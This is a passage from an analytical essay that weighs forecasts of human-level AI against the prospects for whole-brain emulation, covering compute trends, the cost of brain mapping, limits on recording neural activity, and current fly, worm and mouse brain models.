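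Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's September ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts the largest operating one, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre with ten times the computing power would need about ten reactors' worth of electricity, unless chips became more efficient. Power stations and chip factories take years to build.

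Reinforcement learning may slow sooner. When it used only a small share of training compute, developers could multiply the amount it used many times without raising the total much. Once it uses a large share, that amount can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

AI progress can continue even if compute grows more slowly. In the earlier example, where compute and efficiency each triple every year, freezing compute would leave a threefold yearly gain instead of a ninefold one. Equal multiples of compute cut the removable error by equal proportions, so pretraining progress would continue at about half its former speed. It would probably slow more than that, because researchers need compute to find and test better methods.

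Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has a more basic objection. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that text contains little of what people learn by seeing and acting, and that a system trained to predict words lacks the kind of internal model of the world that planning requires. In a recent test that partly supports his view, Epoch AI found that AI systems struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is evidence against his view, because those games also require a player to learn from what happens.

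But LeCun's alternative is machine learning too. He wants systems that learn how the world works by predicting what happens in video and other sensory data. If he is right, human-level AI would arrive later because his approach needs time to mature, but it still wouldn't require copying a brain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding form of human-level AI. They might be giving weight to obstacles that benchmarks miss, but the institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Other careful forecasters have also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls predicting that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours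 by February 2026.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

Human-level AI doesn't have to arrive soon to come before emulation. If emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as in Schons's optimistic schedule, or in 2064, as in Sandberg's model, AI has two to four decades to reach human level first.

A rough calculation shows how slow progress would have to be. Suppose that AI counts as human-level once it succeeds 80% of the time on projects that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from the 16 minutes estimated for OpenAI's researchers, it would need nearly 13 doublings:

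| Time for the 80% horizon to double | Where the pace comes from | Year-long projects at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | METR's recent benchmark trend | early 2031 |
| 10 months | Epoch's index at 6 points a year | 2037 |
| 19 months | OpenAI's own tasks, March to October 2026 | about 2047 |
| 35 months | the pace that would delay AI until Sandberg's date | 2064 |

The third row is the strongest evidence for doubt. If OpenAI's agents keep gaining reliability as slowly as they did this year, human-level AI would arrive at about the same time as emulation on Schons's schedule. This extrapolation is fragile because it extends seven months of data over 20 years and uses a year-long project as a stand-in for human-level work. Even so, the slowest measured pace puts AI about 17 years ahead of Sandberg's median date for emulation. AI would lose that lead only if it progressed at about half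 that pace for almost four decades.

A stall on that scale would show up in several measurements. The 50% and 80% time horizons would both take around three years to double, on real work as well as on benchmarks. The Epoch index would gain fewer than two points a year. Developers would train several generations of models with much more compute but see little improvement, and no new method would drive progress as reinforcement learning did when pretraining flattened. On judgement, the best models would stay close to METR's bar for years without crossing it.

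None of this has happened yet. The latest reading on the index points the other way, as OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than Epoch's figure. Reliability is improving more slowly. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, gave the right answer on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis. A careful human analyst would probably be more consistent. If that percentage and the 80% horizon both barely moved over the next few generations of models, the 2047 row of the table would become much more believable.

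## How fast brains can be mapped and recorded

Even a long slowdown in AI would help emulation only if researchers used the time to collect the wiring maps and activity recordings it needs. Mapping costs far less than it did in the 1980s, and several recent inventions could lower the cost further. Recording has improved too, but in mammals it faces physical limits that more money doesn't remove.

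### How researchers map a brain

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow those fibres, researchers need images in which each point, or voxel, represents a cube of tissue 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. A light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, so until recently only electron microscopes could produce such images.

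Chemical preservation holds the brain's structure in place, so technicians can take as long as they like over the later steps. The standard method is to slice the brain and image the slices with an electron microscope. The greyscale images show the shapes of cells in fine detail but almost nothing about which proteins are at each synapse, even though these proteins help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next.

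Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians fill it with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue in every direction. After 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre fibre is 800 nanometres wide, which a light microscope can resolve. Technicians can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, so the same sample shows some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss.

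The software that traces neurons through the images sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons into one. Proofreaders find these errors by scrolling through the images. According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches, can take 40 hours or more. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading makes up over 95% of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopes.

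The images also require a lot of storage. At 10-nanometre resolution, images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes). Recent software can compress such images up to 128-fold and still leave them good enough for tracing neurons. Even at 128-fold compression, images of a human brain would take up 16 to 22 exabytes.

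### What they have mapped so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the worm's 300 neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed photographs. They had to combine images from several worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms.

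The next complete map of an adult brain came 38 years later, in 2024, when the FlyWire project published a map of a female fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. One team had imaged the whole brain by 2018, but at first reconstructed only 120 neurons, at more than 11 hours each. FlyWire applied better tracing software to the same images, and its proofreaders averaged about 19 minutes a neuron. They put in 33 person-years to finish the map.

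A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed, with about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the map's publication in September 2026, calls it the largest brain map to date. Going from this map to a mouse brain means about 420 times as many neurons but more than 9,000 times the volume, and a microscope has to image all of that volume.

No vertebrate brain map is as complete as the fly's. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has around 100,000 neurons, but proofreading has delayed their maps. The most ambitious of these projects recorded about 70,000 neurons in a fish before mapping the same animal. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the map to be ready in 2026. In its September post, Google Research still described its work on fish and mice as ongoing.

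The largest densely mapped sample of a mammal's brain is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016, recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in the sample while the mouse was alive, then imaged the tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons, the fibres that carry neurons' output.

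The largest mapped sample of human brain is similar in volume. Surgeons treating a patient for epilepsy removed a piece of temporal cortex, and researchers imaged about a cubic millimetre of it, less than a millionth of a human brain. Software found about 16,000 cells, and expert reviewers needed over 3.5 hours to correct its reconstruction of each neuron. The first release included 104 proofread cells.

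Mice are the next target. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects. Schons describes its goals as scanning about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and building the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. In one project, a Harvard-led team with $33 million aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected its funding, though the technical work appears to have continued without the agency. In another, a team led by the Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres elsewhere in the brain, using two 91-beam electron microscopes. Each volume would be about ten times the size of the MICrONS sample but only 2–3% of a mouse brain.

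### The price of a neuron

The first worm map cost about $16,500 a neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals, such as flies and larval zebrafish, cost about $100 a neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about a billion dollars would require the price to fall to $10 a neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in 38 years, halving about every five years. If that pace continued from 2024, the price would reach $10 in the early 2040s and one cent in the 2090s. A map of a human brain would then come long after human-level AI, even by the late forecasts.

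The extrapolation understates how far the price must fall because it doesn't account for differences in neuron size. Mice have about 25 times as much brain volume per neuron as flies, and humans have about 50 times as much. The price per unit of tissue therefore has to fall about 250-fold for the mouse and nearly 500,000-fold for the human. Proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 a neuron in rodents, so the starting price for the mouse is well above $100 a neuron.

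But two prices from different animals are weak evidence of a trend. Proofreading has accounted for most of the cost and delay, so the price could drop suddenly if software took over most of that work.

### What has changed since Wellcome's estimate

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated in 2023 that mapping a complete mouse connectome could take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, producing about 500 petabytes of images at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion.

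Even that budget would be enough only if proofreading a mouse neuron took much less time than it usually has. At 40 hours each, proofreading 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, so $21 billion would pay only $7.50 an hour. Schons recalls that the estimate made brain emulation seem absurd to him. Three inventions changed his mind, and he now thinks researchers could map a mouse in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of a first map in the low hundreds of millions.

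The first is PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025. Older software joined fragments of a neuron mainly by how well they met at the break. PATHFINDER also uses a neural network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, to score whether the joined result has the branching and proportions of a real neuron. It rejects many mistakes that people used to catch, and Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to Wellcome's figures, that reduction would bring the cost of proofreading down to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as imaging.

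The tool's speed leads to a similar conclusion. Schons gives the rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that is the pace of one person using the tool, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or roughly 750 people working full time for five years. That is a large but affordable project. On these numbers, $100 million would barely cover the proofreading, so a total in the low hundreds of millions looks more realistic.

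Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart, and so easier to trace. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 distinct proteins into a mouse's neurons, and each neuron makes its own mixture. If each protein is either present or absent, there are about 260,000 possible combinations. This is far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse, but software mostly needs to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours. When a trace breaks off, the software can look for the same combination on the far side of the gap, even hundreds of micrometres away. In E11 Bio's tests, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

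E11 Bio demonstrated this method on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a fifty-thousandth of the mouse's brain. It would probably be harder to use in people, because living neurons have to make the proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues already rule out optical recording in humans partly because it depends on genetic modification.

Expansion microscopy, the third invention, makes those labels visible and replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. LICONN expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth, enough to trace every neuron in the sample. It imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours.

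No team has yet combined the three on anything close to a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that the new tracing software makes complete maps of a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain affordable, but a mouse brain is 500 times that size. But PATHFINDER and barcodes have shown large gains on real mouse tissue, so Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion is well out of date.

### A human brain in microscope-years

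The fastest electron microscopes capture 100 to 200 million voxels a second. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10-nanometre resolution. At the higher rate, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to image it. A human brain, at 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 2,400 times larger, so it would need roughly 190,000 microscope-years, where a microscope-year is one microscope running for one year.

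LICONN images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre every 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope covers about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. That is slower than electron microscopy, but LICONN's demonstration used an ordinary microscope that captured only about 17 million voxels a second. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope built for large samples, captures 946 million, about 56 times as many. If it could image LICONN's tissue at full speed, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

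| Basis | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope at 200 million voxels a second, without a break | 80 | 190,000 |
| Wellcome's plan of 20 electron microscopes for five years | 100 | 240,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 40–50 electron microscopes for five years | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000 |
| LICONN at its demonstrated speed | 370 | 890,000 |
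| LICONN's tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed (not yet demonstrated) | 7 | 16,000 |

Of these figures, researchers have measured only the brain sizes, LICONN's 6.5 hours and ExA-SPIM's imaging rate. The last row also assumes that one instrument can combine LICONN's resolution with ExA-SPIM's speed, which none has done yet. ExA-SPIM imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours for each colour, but its effective resolution was at best 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, far too coarse to trace every neuron. Its developers are working on a lens that, with more tissue expansion, should reach 50 to 150 nanometres across, still coarser than LICONN's resolution.

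The table also assumes that the microscopes never stop, that no tissue is lost and that a single pass is enough. Such assumptions matter for the electron-microscope estimates, where those based on project plans are up to three times the one based on top speed. For light microscopes, each extra round of protein labelling means imaging the tissue again, so four rounds would raise the estimate from 16,000 to about 64,000. A human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would also be awkward to handle, since it would fill about five cubic metres.

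Even so, a rich country could afford the hopeful case. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000–250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8–4 billion, and they could finish the imaging in a year. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget by volume instead gives $480–720 billion. Schons extrapolates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion, or more than a dollar a neuron, which by his reckoning is still over a hundred times too much for a billion-dollar map.

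Proofreading would be the harder part. At PATHFINDER's rate, a human brain would need about 18 billion hours of checking, the work of about nine million people for a year. The 80-fold saving that makes a mouse map affordable would not be enough for a human map, so software would have to do nearly all the remaining work too. That seems quite likely over a couple of decades, given how fast tracing has improved, but no one has done it yet.

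Coarser maps of the human brain could come much sooner. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, one X-ray beamline could image a whole brain in a little over two years. Its images, at 300 nanometres, show where cells lie and where their long fibres run, but not which neurons connect. Imaging at 15 nanometres would produce 8,000 times as much data. Other groups have used X-rays to resolve individual synapses, but only in the laboratory and much too slowly to map a whole brain.

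### Recording a living brain

Dead brain tissue can be imaged a piece at a time, but a living brain's activity has to be recorded all at once, while the brain is working. Zanichelli and colleagues define a whole-brain recording as one that follows more than 90% of the neurons simultaneously and individually, which nobody has done in any animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded individually at once | Readings per second |
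|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about 150 | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | about 80,000 | 1 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | part of the upper third of the brain | 8–12 |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1 million | 2 |
| Human | 86 billion | about 100 in one probe | fast enough to detect single spikes |

Researchers' failure to record all of the worm's neurons is surprising, since the worm is transparent and has so few. The problem is that it moves. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into loops that tracking software can't follow. The recordings that reached half its neurons lasted 16 minutes each. Schons thinks that even half is possible only in worms held still, and that the most anyone has recorded in freely moving worms is under a third.

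Researchers have come closest to a full recording of brain activity in larval zebrafish, because the fish are transparent and their heads can be held in place. Most of these recordings track calcium, which rises inside a neuron when it fires, but the calcium signal is about a hundred times too slow for the fish's fastest neurons. A newer method detects voltage directly and has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, so far in a single fish. In the adult fly, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and scatter light, so recordings of the whole brain generally blur neighbouring neurons together.

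In mammals, the main obstacle to recording neurons is depth. Brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The million neurons recorded in a mouse, about 1.4% of its brain, all lie in the cortex near the surface. Electrodes can go deeper and detect every spike, but each one damages the tissue it passes through, and even several probes together record at most a few thousand neurons. Optical methods can't be used in people for now, so most human recordings of single neurons come from patients having brain surgery. These recordings usually last 10 to 20 minutes and pick up about one neuron in every 860 million.

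Schons's target of 200 readings a second from each neuron would require 14 billion readings a second for a whole mouse brain. The best mouse recordings manage about 2 million, 7,000 times too few. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. At that pace, it would cover a whole mouse brain in the late 2050s. But part of that growth came from recording across more of the brain's surface, and there isn't much surface left to add. Apart from speculative ideas such as neural dust (tiny implanted sensors), Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that would record every neuron in a mouse at useful speeds.

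In every species, recordings of brain activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life, which makes it hard to observe learning as it happens. They also leave out most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 of the chemicals that adjust how neurons behave, while the mouse brain contains at least 500 different peptides, many of which carry signals.

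### Whether mapping is still the slow part

Optimists can fairly reply that the old case against emulation rested on the cost of mapping, which is now falling quickly. Schons reports that many experts expect software to do most proofreading in the near term, but expect recording every cell in a mammal's brain to remain impossible over the same period. Zanichelli and colleagues draw the same contrast between mapping and recording, and regard mapping a mammal's brain as difficult but not fundamentally limited.

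For the mouse, the reply is largely right. The remaining obstacles to a map are money, microscopes and testing the new methods at scale, and a complete map in the 2030s looks plausible. For a human brain, the reply is right about the direction but not yet about the timing. The cheapest route depends on a microscope that doesn't exist and on software that can remove nearly all of the remaining proofreading. Somebody also has to show first that the methods work on a mouse. A crash programme could shorten this, but even Schons's five years for a mouse would use up most of the time before the 2032 forecast for AI. If AI takes until 2050, mapping may well not be what holds emulation back.

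Recording brain activity could still hold back emulation unless researchers find a way to do without most of it. The usual proposal is to predict how neurons behave from their shape, connections and proteins, all of which researchers can study in dead tissue. They would learn the relationship in small animals, whose brains they can map and record almost completely, then apply it to mice and eventually people. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and expects the studies that would test it to cost tens of millions of dollars. That is much less than a mouse map would cost, so the field could find out fairly cheaply whether it can get around its biggest data problem.

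## How far a wiring diagram is from a working brain model

Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's wiring since 1986, but nobody has yet built a working copy of its nervous system. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so scale can't explain the delay. The map shows which neurons connect, but to build a model, researchers also need to know how strongly each connection acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, which chemicals are altering that response, and how all of this changes as the animal learns.

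### What the map leaves out

Electron microscopes don't measure how strong a synapse is, but they do show its size, from which strength can be estimated. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on slices of mouse cortex in which researchers measured connections electrically, then imaged them, and found that size reliably predicted strength. Researchers would have to check this relationship in other regions and cell types before using it across a whole brain. The images also give only limited information about whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, which depends on the chemicals it releases and the receptors that pick them up.

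Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that let electrical charge through the cell's surface, so the same input can make one neuron fire steadily and another fire in bursts. Researchers measure channels by attaching a fine glass tube to a living cell, one or a few cells at a time. Even for the worm, they have measured only a small subset of the channels, so modellers fill the gaps with values from other species.

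Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond over seconds to hours and can act well beyond a single synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins of this kind, called neuropeptides. One team used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, to measure how signals pass between 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what one would predict from the wiring, because some passed outside the synapses. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides.

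Modellers can try to fill these gaps by adjusting the unknown values until the model's activity matches recordings. But many different sets of values can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings with the wrong values and fail in a new situation. Experiments that switch neurons on or off rule out some of these sets. A fly has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. If neurons that don't share a synapse have little direct effect on each other, researchers could concentrate on the roughly two million pairs that share one.

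### A fly model with one adjustable number

The fruit fly is the best test of how well a brain model works when it is built from little more than a wiring diagram. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to model more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so its favourable description of his model isn't independent.

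The model treats every neuron as the same simple device:

τ · dv/dt = v_rest − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is the voltage it returns to when left alone, g is the combined effect of recent incoming spikes, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

w = s · n · W

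where n is the number of synapses that the map shows between them, s is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one, and W is a single number for the entire brain. Twenty synapses therefore have exactly twice the effect of ten, whichever cells they join.

The sign of each connection, excitatory or inhibitory, came from software that predicted which chemical each neuron releases. The team treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory, and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They also treated dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons as excitatory, although these chemicals act largely as neuromodulators. The time constants came from earlier studies of flies.

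That left only W to fit. The team set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then simulated the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and compared the results with live flies, looking at which neurons became active, what silencing particular neurons did, and whether switching neurons on with light produced the expected behaviour. Of 164 predictions, 91% held. One correct prediction was that a group of taste neurons, whose function had been unclear, inhibits feeding. Another study used the model to work out how different circuits stop a walking fly.

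The model has only one fitted number, so its results are strong evidence that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does. But feeding and grooming were already among the fly's best-understood circuits, and in both the path from the senses to movement is fairly direct. Many of the tests checked only whether a neuron would respond or whether silencing it would matter, which is easier to predict than its exact firing. The model's neurons are also silent until somebody activates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet simulated a fly brain with normal spontaneous activity in all its neurons. Without that activity, a model can't easily show how hunger or an earlier encounter changes what the fly does next.

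Another group used training to fill in the missing values. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, took the connections from partial maps, and let an algorithm adjust the properties of each cell type until the network could judge motion in film clips. The simulated neurons developed the direction preferences that real ones have, and the result depended heavily on having the correct wiring and signs. This approach works when researchers know what a circuit does and can score a model's performance at it. That is easy for motion detection, but nobody could write such a test for most of the human cortex.

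### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the system has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the body moves in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Eon said this was the first such system to produce several behaviours. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human.

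The wiring came from a real fly, but the brain code that Eon published builds on the 2024 model and uses the same borrowed constants and predicted signs. The new part was the link between brain and body, which Eon had not released when The Decoder reported the claim.

The FlyWire map covers only the brain. Most of the motor neurons that move the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons of its own. Engineers therefore needed something other than the brain map to turn the brain's output into joint movements. They also had to decide how the simulated surroundings would activate the fly's sensory neurons.

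Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model works, since other virtual flies move well without one. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a fly body with 67 segments and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it by imitating real flies. It walked, made sharp turns in flight and flew along winding trenches. A controller like this needs only a simple cue, such as a signal to turn left, so the brain model may be contributing no more than that.

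Outsiders could test how much the wiring contributes by scrambling it and checking whether the behaviour breaks down. They could also silence particular neurons in the model and in live flies and compare the effects. Both tests require the full code. Eon may well have been the first to join a model of nearly the whole fly brain to a body, which is useful engineering, but calling the result an emulation of a fly overstates it. A minimal emulation has to represent the diversity of cell types, whereas the published brain model gives every neuron the same properties. The model has 127,400 neurons, about 91% of a 140,000-neuron brain, which is just above the 90% size threshold but below the stricter 95% one.

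### Worms, mice and human-sized networks

Larger models exist, but their makers had to invent more of the wiring:

| Model | Neurons | Source of the connections |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, roundworm (2024) | 136 | Worm map, with strengths fitted to recordings |
| Blue Brain Project, rat cortex (2024) | 4.2 million | Software joined cells whose branches came close together |
| Whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | almost 10 million | Statistical estimates, as no complete map exists |
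| Human cerebellum on the K supercomputer (2021) | 68 billion | Probabilities that depend on distance |
| Fudan University's human brain model (2023) | 86 billion | MRI and PET scans |

The worm should be the easiest animal to emulate. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated body and several versions of the nervous system, but signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the worm couldn't react to its surroundings. In BAAIWorm, signals pass both ways. The simulated worm senses a chemical, zigzags towards it, and senses something different as it moves. The team divided each neuron into compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, checked five neurons against electrical recordings, and gave the others values based on their function. An optimiser then chose the synapses' properties so that the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings.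 The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, performs one behaviour, and can't learn.

The delay is partly organisational. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for years, has argued that no single laboratory has all the expertise needed to model the worm, and that the field should have a dedicated institute. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The lack of a working model so far shows that a wiring diagram is not enough, but it doesn't show that a well-funded team would fail.

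Models of mammalian brain tissue can look realistic and still be wrong. The Blue Brain Project placed 60 types of cell at their measured densities in a virtual block of rat cortex, then pruned the connections until the number of synapses matched experiments. Critics pointed out that the resulting wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. The Allen Institute used richer data to model a small column of mouse visual cortex, and adjusted the connections until the neurons fired as they do in recordings. A later study found that this model produced roughly the right spikes but the wrong electrical currents in the tissue. To correct the currents, the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

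The Fugaku simulation, by the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers, extended detailed modelling to the whole mouse cortex, but it used estimated wiring, so it was mainly a computing achievement.

Fudan's model has as many neurons as a person, but it contains very little information about any person's brain. The team divided a scanned brain into cubes three millimetres wide, averaging about two million neurons each. The scans showed roughly how many neurons each cube contains and how likely two cubes are to connect, and the software assigned the individual connections at random. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, at most half the number in a human brain.

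The team tuned the model to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Its activity correlated with the scans at 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex, and it could partly predict people's emotional ratings of the pictures. But the scans are a weak test of the model, because each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Many different networks could produce the same averages, and the scans can't distinguish the synapses that store one memory from those that store another.

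### Why fixed connections can't learn

Most brain models so far keep their long-term connection strengths fixed. This works over short periods because a brain can do many things without changing those strengths, such as recognising a smell and turning towards it, which takes a fraction of a second. Ongoing activity can carry information a little longer, and some models also include the brief weakening or strengthening of synapses with use. Information that has to last for hours needs a lasting change in the synapses.

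Language models also have fixed parameters while people use them, but they can keep track of a conversation by rereading its text. A brain has no such transcript, so an emulation with fixed synapses would lose track of what it had been doing.

To learn, the model needs update rules, which say how neurons and synapses change with experience. The best-known rule for synapses depends on the timing of spikes:

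Δw = A · e^(−d/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B · e^(−d/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here Δw is the change in strength, d is the time between the two spikes, τ is typically tens of milliseconds, and A and B set the size of the change. A synapse gets stronger if it seems to have helped cause a spike and weaker if it was active too late to do so. This simple version does not reproduce what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Later versions account for several spikes at once or model calcium inside the cell, and they fit laboratory experiments better. It is unknown whether they hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

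Small mistakes in the rules for how connections change strength would be more serious than small mistakes in a fixed strength, because their effects accumulate. If connections strengthen slightly too easily, the neurons they join fire together more often, which strengthens the connections again. Real brains have ways of preventing this, and a model has to reproduce those too. Sedatives, antidepressants and lost sleep all alter learning or mood through chemical processes that simple rules based on when neurons fire leave out. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a recognisable person and then gradually change, much as somebody might on a long course of the wrong drug.

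Better maps won't reveal the rules by which synapses change. To learn those rules, researchers need to know a synapse's state before and after an experience, along with the activity in between. The imaging methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only one of those two states. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one is of limited help, because individuals differ even without training. Even between worms of the same age and sex, 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ. Researchers can observe living tissue for longer, but not in enough detail to follow the chemistry of every synapse.

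The practical alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and preserve different dishes at different times. Testing every combination of a thousand types of neuron, ten chemical conditions, ten patterns of input and ten time points would take a million experiments. The memo on whether emulations could make advanced AI safer estimates that a million such experiments would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, based on a rough estimate of $30–100 per experiment. Neurons in a dish may also follow different rules from neurons in a brain.

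Researchers could instead derive the rules by simulating the molecules in a synapse. The memo's appendix estimates that simulating ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, takes about 2,400 processor-core hours. That figure is based on ten days on one supercomputer node, which implies a node with only ten cores. Modern nodes usually have several times as many, so the true figure is probably higher. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so for now simulating it is far more expensive than running experiments.

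### Models that machine learning fits to recordings

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict recorded brain activity without reproducing the wiring. Such networks are sometimes called neural emulators or digital twins. One team trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network used eye position to work out what reached the retina, and also took account of the mouse's running speed and pupil size. A shared core learned patterns common to eight mice, so adapting the network to a new animal meant retraining only the outer parts. The network predicted how neurons would respond to new films, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones.

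A digital-brain initiative at Stanford University, which The Transmitter covered on 2 November 2026, is a project of the same kind. Developers might also use models like these to improve AI, whether or not the models lead to an emulation.

Under the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, these models are simulations. They reproduce the activity, but nothing inside the network corresponds to a particular synapse or receptor, so a researcher can't block one receptor in the model to see what a drug would do. The models are also reliable mainly in situations like those in their training data, so a network trained on mice watching films may be little use for predicting how a mouse escapes from a cat.

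The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. To model courtship in flies, one team silenced 23 types of visual neuron in males, one type at a time, and recorded how their behaviour changed. The model had one unit for each type, and when the team trained it on data from flies with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. They trained it only on behaviour, but its units' activity had a 35% correlation with that of the real neurons. Training like this pushes a model towards having the right internal causes, at least at the level of cell types.

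Predicting brain activity for longer takes much more data. A project that pooled recordings from 284 worms could predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The project's scaling curve suggests that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is feasible for worms, but nobody can record a whole mouse brain even once. If a model of this kind did reach human-level ability, it would be a success for machine learning, with brain recordings as the training data.

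### What an emulation would cost to run

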